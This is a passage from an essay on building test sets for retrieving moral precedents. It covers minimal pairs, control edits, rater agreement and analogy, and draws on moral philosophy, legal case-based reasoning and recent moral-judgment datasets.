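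Warren Quinn argues that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs. Police need less justification than an ordinary citizen to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no less bad than one by a citizen. Raters who answer "Was this permissible?" may therefore disagree with raters who answer "How bad was this?", even about the same pair. A test should ask the same question that the judgments in the case store answer.

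Past decisions cannot replace judgment about which details are morally decisive, because a decision can depend on a detail that shouldn't matter. Rachels describes babies with Down's syndrome, some of whom are born with a blocked intestine. Because of the syndrome, parents and doctors sometimes refused the operation to clear the blockage and let the baby die, while babies with the syndrome but no blockage lived. A store of actual decisions would contain this as a minimal pair in which the blockage is the decisive detail.

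### The same detail in a different case

Even a perfect pair supports only a limited conclusion. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objected to Rachels's inference from one pair of cases to a claim about killing and letting die in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this inference works only if a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every pair where it alone varies. Kagan traces this requirement to the "Additive Assumption", the view that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate effects of its features.

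He asks why the effects should add up instead of, say, multiplying. If they multiplied, a factor would make no difference wherever another factor was zero. He also points out that someone could describe another pair of cases that differ only in that one is a killing and the other a letting die, and in that pair the killing could seem far worse. If the two pairs are equally good evidence, the method proves both that killing is worse and that it isn't. Some philosophers, including Malm and Purves, have defended the method against these criticisms.

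For a retrieval test, the problem arises even if the Additive Assumption is true. Take the case of someone reading another person's private words, and vary both the motive and the permission:

| Motive | Without permission | With permission |
|---|---|---|
| Fears a suicide | permissible | permissible |
| Curious | wrong | permissible |

The motive changes the verdict only if there is no permission, and permission changes it only if the reader is merely curious. Adding fixed weights can produce this pattern. Suppose the intrusion counts −2, preventing a death +5 and permission +4, and an act is permissible if the total is above zero. A curious reader then scores −2 without permission and +2 with it, while a reader trying to prevent a death scores +3 without permission and +7 with it. Each feature's weight stays the same, but whether it changes the verdict depends on the other features.

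An answer key therefore has to record whether a feature such as motive is decisive in a particular case, given the other facts, rather than in general. Someone has to judge every version of a case, because a single list of important features isn't enough to label thousands of automatically edited cases. Some of the versions that GPT-4 wrote for Feng and colleagues, for example, probably have the same correct judgment as the original.

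### Holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy's holism goes further, because it allows even the direction in which a feature counts to change with the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may lose all force, rather than remain a good reason that something else outweighs. A receptive audience "enables" the humour to be a reason, and a gloomy mood can "intensify" that reason.

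Some opponents of holism try to explain such examples by building the context into the reason, so that the real reason is "funny, harmless and welcome to this audience". Other philosophers accept holism but deny that it rules out principles, because the ways in which context changes a reason may themselves follow rules. On one reading of Kant, for example, it is a general rule that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only if the act is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

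The outcome of this dispute matters for a case store, perhaps more than for a list of rules. If no feature even tended to count the same way in different cases, we could learn nothing about Q1 from S1. But even Dancy allows features to have a default direction, which the context can cancel or reverse.

Marcello Guarini defends a position closer to ordinary principles in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013). He relies on contributory standards, rules under which a feature counts for or against an act without settling the verdict. In a strong version, the feature has the same weight everywhere. He prefers a weak version, in which the feature always counts in the same direction but its weight can vary. Careful planning might make a killing worse if the killers are bank robbers, but less bad in a war of self-defence if it keeps the killing within the laws of war.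 The killing counts against the act in both cases. Guarini also accepts that some conditions cancel a reason, as when a promise has become impossible to keep, as long as the list of conditions is short enough for people to use in an argument.

He objects to the most extreme holism on the grounds that someone who learned nothing from old cases that carried over to new ones would have to store a separate verdict for every combination of features, and could not judge a new combination. A case store has the same problem. Retrieving S1 for Q1 makes sense only if preventing a death counts in favour of an intrusion in a flat as well as in a hospital.

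In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini compares three cases that help show whether a feature still counts when something else outweighs it. A large man is stuck in the only exit of a cave, and everyone inside will die unless he moves. In the first case they kill him, in the second they wound him gravely, and in the third they ask him to make a small effort and he frees himself. Even if all three acts are permissible, the killing resembles the wounding much more than it resembles the request. Someone defending the killing might cite the wounding as a precedent, but it would be almost perverse to cite the request. Guarini argues that this is because killing and wounding continue to count against the act even when saving everyone outweighs them. He treats a standard's ability to explain similarity across a wide range of cases as evidence for it, and such a range is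 a better basis for a general claim than one pair.

All three cave cases have the same verdict, so the verdicts can't determine which precedent should come first. The answer key also has to record the reason for each verdict. Some edits, such as turning the wounding into a killing, should change the ranking even though they don't change the verdict. A control edit is therefore safest if it leaves both the verdict and the reasons unchanged.

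The dispute between Dancy and Guarini affects how S3 relates to Q1. If permission outweighs an intrusion, S3 is a justified intrusion, so it has something in common with Q1. If permission means that no intrusion took place, the two cases share only their setting. S1 is the better precedent for Q1 either way, so the answer key can rank it above S3 without resolving the dispute.

### Similar cases with opposite verdicts

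*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) also studied similarity inside a small neural network. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. In each case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die, usually with a motive, a consequence or both.

Some of the labels in Guarini's training data follow a common reaction to a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. A person wakes up connected to a famous violinist, who will die if the person disconnects. Thomson compared this to pregnancy after rape. In Guarini's data, allowing someone to die to escape an imposed burden is labeled permissible, but killing for the same purpose, as in an abortion, is labeled impermissible. He takes no position on whether these labels are right. They make the difference between killing and letting die decisive here, although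 Rachels found that it made no difference in his bathtub example.

In one case, Jill kills Jack to free herself from a burden that would keep her in bed for nine months and invade her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, in line with its training. But the network represents each case internally as a list of 24 numbers, much like an embedding, and this case's list was closer to the average of the permissible cases than to the average of the impermissible ones. According to Guarini, the escape from a burden pulled the case toward the permissible group, but the last layer of the network gave more weight to the killing.

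This was a toy model, as he acknowledges, and he used the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely each group is spread. Another measure of distance might give a different result. Still, the model shows how a system can classify a case one way and place it among cases with the opposite verdict, without either result being a malfunction.

Guarini uses this to explain how people revise their moral views. Someone might condemn abortion after rape, approve of disconnecting the violinist, and then notice how similar the cases are. They can keep both verdicts without logical contradiction. But if they grant the similarity, they have to change one verdict or name a difference between the cases that justifies keeping both.

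If raters give opposite verdicts on any minimal pair and nobody can say which difference between the cases justifies them, the pair isn't ready to use. It is less clear which verdict should change. Paulo (2019) observes in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered* that most advocates of case-based moral reasoning are not very explicit about how they resolve inconsistencies. A benchmark's editors should at least record which verdicts they changed and why.

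### Distinguishing a precedent

*Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) points out that Anglo-American courts are supposed to decide similar cases similarly, though the doctrine doesn't define similarity. A lawyer can therefore "distinguish" an unfavourable precedent by arguing that its facts differ from those of the new case in a way that matters to the reason for the decision. If the curious flatmate in Q2 cited S1 in her defence, her friend could answer that the nurse was trying to prevent a death, which is a material difference.

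The flatmate might in turn try to distinguish S2 by saying that it happened in a hospital. Whether this argument works depends on why S2 was wrong. She has a point if the reason was a nurse's professional duty of confidentiality, which she doesn't have, but the hospital is irrelevant if the reason was that nobody should read private papers out of curiosity. So even the change of setting in the diary example is harmless only given a particular reason for the verdict.

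Rissland and Ashley built these ideas into HYPO, a 1980s program for trade secret disputes. It compared cases along "dimensions", patterns of fact that strengthen or weaken one side as they vary. One dimension was the number of times a company had disclosed its own secret, and each disclosure weakened its claim.

Many moral details also come in degrees. The nurse's fear might be based on a suicide note, a worrying remark or a vague feeling. The verdict changes somewhere along this scale, and people will disagree about where. A pair from the two ends is a better test of the retriever, because the result for a pair near the middle depends largely on who the raters were.

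A later program, CATO, taught law students to argue with precedents, including how to distinguish an opponent's case. In a controlled experiment, it taught the basic skills as effectively as an accomplished instructor. CATO contained a hierarchy of reasons why a difference between cases did or didn't matter, and could generate a different interpretation of the same case for each side. An answer key has to be based on one interpretation, which is another reason to write that interpretation down.

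### Contrary precedents

The legal programs also suggest an objection to minimal pairs. HYPO sorted the cases it found by relevance to the dispute and selected the best ones for each side. Another program, BankXX, collected cases for and against a claim and gave little value to further cases for a side that already had plenty. By this standard, a retriever that returns S2 for Q1 is working correctly, because S2 shows that reading the messages would have been wrong without the danger. A reader could not learn this from S1 alone.

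This is a good argument against requiring the retriever to exclude S2. A test that counted S2 as an error whenever it appeared in the top three would penalize sound research. Paired accuracy doesn't require excluding S2, because it depends only on the order of the results.

The order in which cases are ranked matters because the language model often won't get both. Suppose the store holds S1 and nine near-copies in which the nurse is curious, bored or spiteful, and the system gives the model three cases. A retriever that finds all ten but can't distinguish the motives will leave S1 out 70% of the time. The model then sees three cases of wrongdoing and no sign that a good reason could change the verdict.

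S1 shares its motive with Q1 and S2 doesn't, so S1 is more relevant to Q1 whatever its recorded judgment. Putting S1 first therefore doesn't favor one outcome.

The order doesn't indicate how to use each case, so a fuller test would also score each case's role. For Q1, the system should follow S1, distinguish S2 because of the motive, and set S3 aside because nobody gave permission. For Q2, it should follow S2 and distinguish S1. Most retrievers only produce similarity scores, so role scoring applies to the language model that reads the cases, or to a reranker that labels them. Scoring order and role separately would show whether a bad decision came from the search or from the reading. This matters because some of the models tested by Yao and colleagues moved toward whatever decisions the retrieved cases contained.

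Some queries have no correct order for S1 and S2. If the flatmate is worried about her friend but also loves gossip, both are relevant, and the key should only require both to appear near the top. Guarini describes a similar deadlock between two lawyers who cite equally similar precedents with opposite outcomes. One of them might win by showing that her position fits better with a range of other decisions, but testing that would require more than a single pair.

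### Whose verdict has to change

A court can settle the outcome of a legal precedent, but nobody has that authority over moral cases, so a benchmark has to rely on raters. One way to reduce disagreement is to begin with cases that nearly everyone judges alike. The research project Machine Ethics starts from such cases, works out which features and duties are relevant to them, and then derives a principle for balancing the duties.

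However, people can agree about every past dispute and still disagree about the next one, because they give different weights to the considerations involved. Guarini (2003) made this point in *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, against a computational theory of moral reasoning by Paul Thagard. Two raters might both approve of the frightened nurse, one because saving a life outweighs privacy and the other because nurses must protect their patients. Only the first reason clearly applies to the flatmate. Raters should therefore judge the queries as well as the stored cases, and a pair of queries belongs in the main test only if the verdict also changes between the two queries.

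Showing each rater both versions of a case can affect their answers. *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, a study of jury instructions, found that people's understanding of "knowingly" and "recklessly" could shift with the other mental states mentioned alongside them. A rater who sees the frightened nurse next to the curious one will also guess that the motive is supposed to matter. Giving S1 and S2 to different people avoids this, but then nobody can observe how many individuals would have changed their verdict.

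If the two groups of raters are comparable, and a fraction a calls S1 permissible while a fraction b calls S2 permissible, we can still infer that at least a − b of people would change their verdict in the expected direction. For example, if 60% call S1 permissible and 40% call S2 permissible, the majority verdict changes, but as few as 20% of people might change theirs. More generally, if a fraction t gives the expected verdict on each case, at least 2t − 1 would change their verdict, so t has to be above 75% to guarantee that most people would.

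There seems to be no standard agreement threshold for moral pairs, but 75% on each case is a reasonable minimum. Showing that a case meets it takes more raters than one might expect. If 16 out of 20 raters agree, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 58% to 92%, so the true share could easily be below 75%. If 85 out of 100 agree, the interval runs from 77% to 91%, which is entirely above the threshold.

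A high threshold for agreement among raters leaves only clear cases, but people are more likely to need precedents for unclear ones. The contested pairs are therefore worth keeping in a separate part of the test, with the share of raters on each side. A retriever's failure on these pairs is weaker evidence of a fault than a failure on the clear ones.

Averages can also conceal a disagreement between groups. Suppose 90% of one group thinks the frightened nurse acted permissibly, but only 30% of another group does, because its members regard a diary as off limits whatever the danger. If the groups are the same size, the average is 60%, which describes neither. If both groups condemn the curious nurse, the motive is decisive for the first group but not for the second, so a single answer key can't represent both.

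A better approach is to make a separate answer key for each group and report scores separately on the pairs where the keys differ. Imagine a test with 70 pairs whose verdict changes for both groups, 15 for group A only and 10 for group B only. A retriever passes 35 of the shared pairs, 9 of A's and 2 of B's. It scores 44 out of 85 (52%) by A's key and 37 out of 80 (46%) by B's. These scores are close because most of the pairs in each key are shared. On the pairs that belong to one group only, it scores 60% for A and 20% for B, which would suggest that the retriever represents A's concerns better. But with so few pairs, the confidence intervals overlap (36% to 80% for A and 6% to 51% for B). A benchmark for comparing groups needs many more of the pairs on which they disagree.

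Experts may deserve their own key. According to *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, an article on legal reasoning, the similarity people perceive between two cases depends on their knowledge, training and experience. A nurse may notice a breach of professional duty in S2 that a flatmate would miss. A larger sample won't settle whether her view should count for more in a case about a shared flat, because that is a moral question.

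### Precedents with welcome outcomes

Raters may also judge relevance by whether they like the result. The original evidence comes from two experiments in Braman and Nelson's *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2007), the first with undergraduates and the second with undergraduates and law students. Participants read a mock newspaper article that described a discrimination dispute and an earlier case that had been cited as a precedent.

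In both experiments, participants were more likely to consider the earlier case analogous if its outcome supported their policy views in the new dispute. The bias seemed greatest when the two cases were moderately similar, which leaves the most room for interpretation. Legal training did not appear to reduce it.

This bias should affect minimal pairs less than far analogies, because the wording in a minimal pair is nearly the same and raters mainly have to judge one change. In a far analogy, such as the one between a nurse's diary and a friend's messages, the cases are moderately similar at best, and a rater who cares strongly about privacy may reject S1 as a precedent for Q1 because S1 permits an intrusion.

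It is easy to hide the recorded judgments while people rate relevance, but many raters will guess the verdict from the facts. A further check is to show half the raters S1 with the judgment "permissible" and the other half the same facts with the judgment "wrong". If the two halves disagree about how relevant S1 is to Q1, the judgment is influencing their answers. Asking raters for their own verdict on Q1 would then show whether each favours the precedent that agrees with it.

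## Writing near-identical cases that should be told apart

The writer of a minimal pair starts from a case with a clear verdict, picks a fact that the verdict seems to depend on, and changes that fact with the smallest natural edit. Raters then judge both versions, and the designer discards the pair if they give both the same verdict.

The smallest edit isn't always a natural one. In S1, a nurse reads a patient's diary because she fears that the patient will attempt suicide that night. Negating the verb would add only two words, but not fearing a suicide is an odd reason to read a diary, and a retriever might respond to that oddity instead of the sentence's content. In S2, she reads it "out of curiosity", which sounds natural but replaces eleven words with three, so a retriever could tell the two cases apart by length.

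### One edit of each kind

Consent, intention, role, knowledge and the available alternatives are good places to look for a decisive detail, because a few words about any of them can reverse a verdict. These examples are invented, and raters might reject some of them:

| Detail | Case, with both wordings | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Lena asked Tom if she could read his messages aloud at dinner. He said **yes / no**. She read them. | permissible | wrong |
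| Intention | A patient had talked about suicide. A nurse read his diary **to see if he had a plan / to have a story for her friends**. | permissible | wrong |
| Role | Before an appointment, a clinic's **doctor / gardener** opened the patient's test results. | permissible | wrong |
| Knowledge | Ravi sold a neighbour a second-hand bicycle. He **had no idea / knew** that it was stolen. | permissible | wrong |
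| Alternatives | A hiker caught in a blizzard broke the window of an empty cabin to get inside. The door was **locked / open**. | permissible | wrong |

To isolate the motive, the intention example in the table changes only the nurse's aim, and the patient has talked about suicide in both versions. S1 and S2 differ in danger as well as motive, because S2 doesn't mention suicide and readers will assume that the patient is safe. The table's example has a less certain verdict, since some raters may think that somebody had to read the diary, whatever the nurse's reason. A designer can keep S1 and S2 for their clearer verdicts, as long as the answer key describes the decisive detail as an attempt to prevent a likely death, not as motive alone.

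The role edit also changes several things. A clinic's doctor normally has the patient's permission, a reason to look at the results and the training to understand them, and the gardener has none of these. That may be unavoidable, because roles matter morally through the permissions and duties that come with them. But the answer key should record which of these differences the verdict depends on.

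Knowledge often affects blame more than permissibility. A rater may think it was wrong for Ravi to sell a stolen bicycle but excuse him if he didn't know it was stolen. Changing what Ravi knew then changes the answer to "Is Ravi to blame?" but not to "Was the sale wrong?", so the writer has to choose a question before making any edits. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of how language models represent moral reasoning, includes ten handwritten pairs with the same scenario but different questions. One question asks about a rule and the other about consequences, and the correct answers are opposite.

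A pair that raters reject may still be useful as a control edit. For example, if Tom has said yes, Lena's motive for reading his messages aloud probably doesn't affect the verdict. The pair can serve as a control if raters also give the same reason for both verdicts.

### Moral Stories and its contrast set

Some datasets already group related cases. *Moral Stories* (2020) presents short narratives of seven sentences each: a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. Either action completes the story begun by the first three sentences, so each narrative yields two stories with opposite verdicts. In one narrative, Todd wants to get ready for the next school day. In the immoral version, he cleans his sneakers, then does badly on a test because he hasn't studied.

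These aren't minimal pairs, because the whole action changes, not just one fact about it. A retriever could tell Todd's two stories apart by the word "sneakers".

The ETHICS dataset, from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), covers justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. Workers on a Japanese dataset, *JETHICS* (2025), covered several of the same categories by writing one opening sentence and then several continuations of it. A tester could treat each group of continuations as a contrast set, but the workers wrote them freely, so they can differ in many ways at once.

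Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, made proper edits. He took the first 333 rows of Moral Stories, edited them in four ways, and tested a classifier that labels actions as moral or immoral:

| Edit | Example | Correct label | Stories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different norm | "It's rude to wake people up" becomes "It's rude to let people sleep in too late" | stays | 333 | 98.2% |
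| Biased wording | Murray "provocatively" gets down on the ground to greet a cat | stays | 328 | 71.6% |
| Changed fact | a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of cigarettes | reverses | 188 | 51.6% |
| Different names or genders | Jane becomes Sekou | stays | 324 | 100% |

The same classifier scored 99.55% on 2,000 unedited stories. Fitzgerald's abstract gives the starting score as 99.8%, which the Moral Stories team reported for its own model. Some edits that reversed the label were only three to five words long.

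A classifier that ignored the label-reversing edits would have scored close to 0%, so a score of 51.6% means this one responded to about half of them. The classifier did much better when the edit changed the setting (71% of 35 stories) than when it changed an object, as with the cigarettes (26% of 23). Even with so few stories, the 95% Wilson intervals (55% to 84% and 13% to 46%) don't overlap. Fitzgerald suggests this is because Moral Stories usually states the setting early and in a phrase of its own, and mentions objects in passing. If he is right, a writer who always puts the decisive detail in the same place will get a score that applies only to details in that place.

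Fitzgerald worked alone and reports no independent check of the new labels, some of which are doubtful. In one story, George calls an ambulance for a minor cut from a nail. Fitzgerald made the nail rusty and relabelled the call as moral, although the cut is still minor and hardly bleeds. Another of his published examples appears to keep its old label after an edit that should have reversed it. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may therefore be due to wrong labels.

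The biased wordings have the opposite problem, since some of them change more than the wording. Accuracy was 77% when the text asserted a verdict, as in "behaves morally by", but 59% when it only implied one. One edit that implied a verdict turns a father who encourages his children to explore into one who "puts his kids in danger" by doing so. If the children really are in danger, the verdict arguably should change. Fitzgerald notes that these edits come close to changing the facts.

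The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. The classifier was based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and it only had to label stories, not rank them as precedents.

### Control edits

Control edits need their own rules. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to change exactly one irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather or the time of day, or to delete one sentence of background. The model was instructed to leave relationships, intentions and outcomes unchanged and to alter no more than about 10% of the text.

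These are sensible limits, but no list of irrelevant details works for every case. The time of day is usually irrelevant. In S1, however, the nurse fears a suicide "that night". If the danger were a month away, she could talk to a doctor instead of opening the diary.

Longer additions test whether a model can find the moral content of a case among clutter. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, built the MORPH-1K benchmark for this purpose. It has 1,000 vignettes of roughly 100 words each, which GPT-5.4 wrote to cover a wide range of moral concerns and social settings. The team then added either a short emotional narrative before the vignette, irrelevant details inside it, or an unrelated chat history.

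Eight language models listed the morally relevant features of each vignette with and without the additions. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same. To measure this, Kilov and colleagues embedded the features, matched each one with the most similar feature in the other list, and averaged the cosine similarities. The averages ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated vignettes. A much smaller model, which the team included to check that the measure could detect failures, scored close to the level for unrelated vignettes in several conditions.

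Even carefully chosen details that are meant to be irrelevant can turn out to matter morally. In one vignette, Anika wants to pay an agency to look after her ageing relatives, because the family's traditional way of dividing the work puts pressure on the women. The added details include a ticking clock, a spoon tapping a glass, and Anika's job as a nurse. The clock and the spoon are irrelevant, but a nurse might have a stronger duty to help with the care, or a better reason to want a rest from it.

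One of the team's automatic checks compared the share of moral vocabulary before and after an edit, so it wouldn't catch a problem like this. Two experts also reviewed the edited vignettes and stopped after 30, when they agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. Even if all 30 were fine, the Wilson interval for the share of faulty vignettes would extend to 11%, or about 110 vignettes in the full set.

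The similarity measure is also circular if the test is meant to evaluate embeddings. Kilov and colleagues used an embedding model, Qwen3 Embedding 8B, to decide whether two lists had the same moral content, but whether such models can detect small moral differences is what a retrieval test has to establish. They concede that the changes in the number of features could reflect moral shifts that their measure is too coarse to detect.

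Unrelated vignettes are also an easy baseline to beat. Lists of features for S1 and S2 would probably both include privacy, trust and the patient's vulnerability, so they could easily be far more similar to each other than lists for unrelated cases, even though the verdicts are opposite. The similarity between the lists for the two halves of a minimal pair would be a better baseline. For a retriever, it's simpler to check whether the ranking stays the same.

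The short narratives in MORPH-1K came from an earlier study with a less favourable result, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 "moral distractors", half of them texts and half images, with positive, neutral or negative emotional content. A text might describe a picnic (positive) or a foul smell (negative). They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because these could excuse someone from their usual duties.

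Shaw and colleagues placed the distractors before cases from three existing collections and measured how a model's answer probabilities changed. In ambiguous dilemmas, the distractors shifted the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In clear cases, the negative distractors made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the action that followed the moral rules. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help.

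In the clear cases, negative texts lowered the probability of the rule-following action by at most 9 points compared with neutral texts, so most of Llama's 30-point drop came from adding any text. Without the neutral texts, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of unpleasant content. A retrieval test also needs neutral texts for comparison, because added text on any subject can move an embedding.

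The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Shaw and colleagues mostly tested small models, and the effects were smaller for GPT-4.1, the largest of the four. Kilov and colleagues tested newer models at high reasoning effort. They also asked for relevant features, while Shaw and colleagues asked for decisions or verdicts. A model could list the same considerations in both conditions but weigh them differently.

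The way the text was presented may also have mattered. In MORPH-1K, the question about "the following story" comes after the distractor, which makes it fairly clear that the distractor isn't part of the story. In one of the collections that Shaw and colleagues used, the distractor and the dilemma happen to the same person and are joined by the word "Later". In its written reasoning, one model treated an unpleasant experience with a roommate as a possible influence on the person's decision, which is arguably a reasonable way to read a story. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove their distractors are irrelevant for every purpose.

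A test of retrieval should probably start with small control edits. If a 20-word case follows a paragraph about a picnic, most of the query is about the picnic, and a bi-encoder must encode all of it in one embedding. Failing on that query would be a real weakness, since people tell long stories, but it would be little evidence of how the retriever responds to a change of wording. Reporting the two results separately is more informative.

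### Edits made from meaning graphs

Writing thousands of pairs by hand would be slow, and software can make some kinds of edit very consistently. Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, used Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom. Their program parses an English sentence into a graph, changes one part of the graph, and generates a new sentence from the result. It makes four kinds of change:

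- It negates a statement, so that "approve" becomes "not approve".
- It swaps the person or thing that acts with the one acted upon.
- It replaces a word with its opposite, such as "good" with "bad".
- It replaces a word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird".

A second model then estimates whether each sentence entails the other. The program rejects the edit if both entailments seem to hold, or if either has an estimated probability above 0.8, because the meaning may not have changed. From 1,012 sentences in one collection, 558 negations passed this filter, but only 216 replacements with a more general word did. Michail and colleagues inspected 200 pairs from each of their three datasets and considered at least 99% of them valid.

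The test compares the original and edited sentences with a translation of the original into another language. An embedding model should rate the translation as more similar to the original than to the edited version. Across more than 275 languages, the models detected negation most reliably, and the other three edits were about equally hard. Even the best models made mistakes, and all of them did worse on longer texts. In one dataset, accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs, although the program had edited only one sentence in each paragraph. This matters for moral cases, where a decisive detail may appear in only one sentence out of ten.

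Qwen3 Embedding 8B, the model that Kilov and colleagues used to compare lists of features, ranked the original above the edited sentence about 80% of the time. Many of the languages tested are rare, so it might do better in English. But it made these errors despite an instruction to represent every detail of the text, which is some reason to doubt that it would detect every change in a list of moral features.

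The edits would need more work before they could serve as moral minimal pairs. The filter checks that the meaning has changed, but the verdict may stay the same. Swapping the roles in S1 could also produce a sentence in which a diary reads a nurse. Michail and colleagues accept such odd sentences as valid tests of meaning, but raters can't give a sensible verdict on them.

A person wrote the original sentence, but a program generated the edited one. An embedding model that favours natural sentences would therefore have an advantage, because the edited sentence is always the wrong answer. Adding a query for which the edited sentence is the right answer would remove that advantage, as Q2 does for the diary cases. The designer could also generate both sentences from graphs, so that neither sounds more natural.

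### Checks from criminal law

Criminal cases are closer to moral ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, made 11,478 pairs of them to correct models that continue to find a defendant guilty after a decisive fact has changed. Each pair consists of a Chinese criminal case in which the facts establish the charge and an edited version in which they don't. In the edited version, an element of the offence is missing, the act is justified (by self-defence, for example), or the defendant isn't responsible, perhaps because of age or mental illness.

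A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first removed expressions that gave away the court's decision. It then looked for possible edits, wrote the new version and reviewed it against a checklist of eleven points, with up to two rounds of revision. Several of these points apply just as well to moral cases:

- **The edit has to cover every act that would justify the original verdict.** If the curious nurse also sends photos of the diary to a friend, giving her a good reason to read it isn't enough.
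- **The new fact has to hold at the time of the act.** A nurse who opens the diary out of boredom and then finds a suicide note wasn't trying to save anyone when she opened it.
- **The old fact has to go.** A nurse can't be "merely curious" in the first sentence and afraid for the patient's life in the third.
- **Only one ground for the verdict may change.** If the new version adds both a danger and the patient's permission, nobody can tell which of them made the difference.
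- **The text may not reveal the verdict.** Phrases such as "had every right to" would let a retriever match verdicts instead of facts.
- **The new fact has to fit the story.** If every permissible version ends with the same stock sentence, a retriever can learn to recognise the sentence.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of ignorance. Someone who doesn't know that goods are stolen lacks a fact that is part of the offence. Someone who knows this but thinks that selling stolen goods is legal is mistaken about the law, which excuses them only if the mistake was unavoidable. Writers of moral cases should make the same distinction. Raters will probably be more forgiving of a nurse who mistakes a diary for a medical chart than of one who sees nothing wrong with reading diaries.

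Wang and colleagues had the program try justifications and excuses first, because it would otherwise have produced too many cases with a missing element of the offence, which are the easiest to write. A collection of moral pairs could just as easily fill up with pairs that differ only in whether someone consented, because changing "yes" to "no" takes a single word. A fixed quota for each kind of detail would prevent this.

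The automatic review was useful but not sufficient. Of 20,055 suitable cases, 12,564 reached human review, where two graduate students of criminal law judged each pair independently and a law professor settled their disagreements. They discarded another 1,086 pairs, almost 9% of those that had passed the automatic checks, which left usable pairs for 57% of the original cases. At that rate, a designer who wants 100 moral pairs would need to start with about 175 drafts, and probably more, because no statute settles the verdict in a moral case.

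The students agreed on 88% of the pairs, but they kept the great majority, so two people who discarded pairs at random at the same rate would have agreed on at least 75%. The students decided whether to keep each pair after seeing both versions and the intended reason for the change. That is a good way to find badly written edits, but moral pairs also need verdicts from raters who don't know what the writer intended.

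For a second test, Wang and colleagues deleted facts from cases instead of changing them. One version omitted only background information and still supported the charge, while another omitted a fact the charge required. The instructions required deletions of similar size, so that a model couldn't succeed by treating every shorter text as weak evidence.

The same design would help with the diary cases, where S2 is much shorter than S1. Suppose that in the original the nurse, "who had worked on the ward for eleven years", read the diary "because she feared that he would attempt suicide". Deleting the first phrase removes nine words without changing the verdict, while deleting the second removes eight words that contain her justification. If both deletions change a retriever's scores by the same amount, the retriever is probably responding to text length, or to any change at all, rather than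 to the reason for the verdict.

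## Writing dissimilar cases that should be matched

Minimal pairs don't show whether a retriever ranks S3, the case of the flatmate who had permission, above a precedent with the right reason but a different setting. Testing this requires far analogies.

S1 and Q1 take place in different settings, but they make a poor far analogy because their wording is so similar. In both, someone reads something "because she fears that" a person "will attempt suicide that night". The two sentences use 17 different words between them and share 11. Q1 and S3 also use 17 different words but share only six, so a retriever that merely counted shared words would put S1 first. A harder test needs new vocabulary as well as a new setting, as in these two invented cases:

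- **S4.** While a climber was lost in a storm, the warden of a mountain hut opened her sealed letter to work out her route. Judgment: permissible.
- **S5.** While a climber was out in fine weather, the warden of a mountain hut opened her sealed letter to pass an idle hour. Judgment: wrong.

S4 is a precedent for Q1 and S5 for Q2. The only words that S4 shares with Q1 are "a" and "the".

### Shared objects and shared relations

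The best-known theory of analogy is structure mapping, which the psychologist Dedre Gentner developed in the early 1980s. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) uses it to distinguish three things two stories can share. Object attributes are features of the people and things involved. First-order relations connect those objects, as when a hunter shoots at a hawk. Higher-order relations connect other relations, usually as cause and effect. An analogy matches each object in one story with one in the other so that the same system of relations holds in both, whether or not the objects resemble each other.

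In one of their stories, a hunter whose arrows have no feathers shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses. She offers him some of her feathers, and he is so grateful that he promises never to shoot at a hawk again. In the analogous story, a country attacks its neighbour with badly aimed missiles. The neighbour offers it computers, and it accepts them and promises not to attack again. The surface match keeps the bird and the weapon, but the gift leads to a betrayal. An eagle gives a sportsman feathers to win the same promise, and he later shoots her down with a bolt that carries them.

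Combining these levels gives four kinds of pair. For Q1, the flatmate who fears a suicide, they could be:

| | Same reason as Q1 | Different reason |
|---|---|---|
| Similar people and objects | Literal similarity: a housemate opens a friend's emails for fear of an overdose | Surface match: S3, the flatmate with permission |
| Different people and objects | Analogy: S4, the warden in the storm | First-order match: S2, the curious nurse |

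All four cases involve someone looking at another person's private words. What varies is who and where they are, and why they look.

MoralDM, a program that compares new moral dilemmas with solved ones, relies on structure mapping. Structure mapping describes what two cases can have in common, but it can't determine which common feature should decide a moral question. Two stories might share a long chain of causes and differ only in whether somebody consented, and the consent might matter more than the whole chain. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) describes a proposal by Holyoak and Thagard that the purpose of a comparison should guide the mapping. The purpose of comparing a case with a moral precedent is to reach a verdict, so the two must share a relation that the verdict depends on.

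### What people remember

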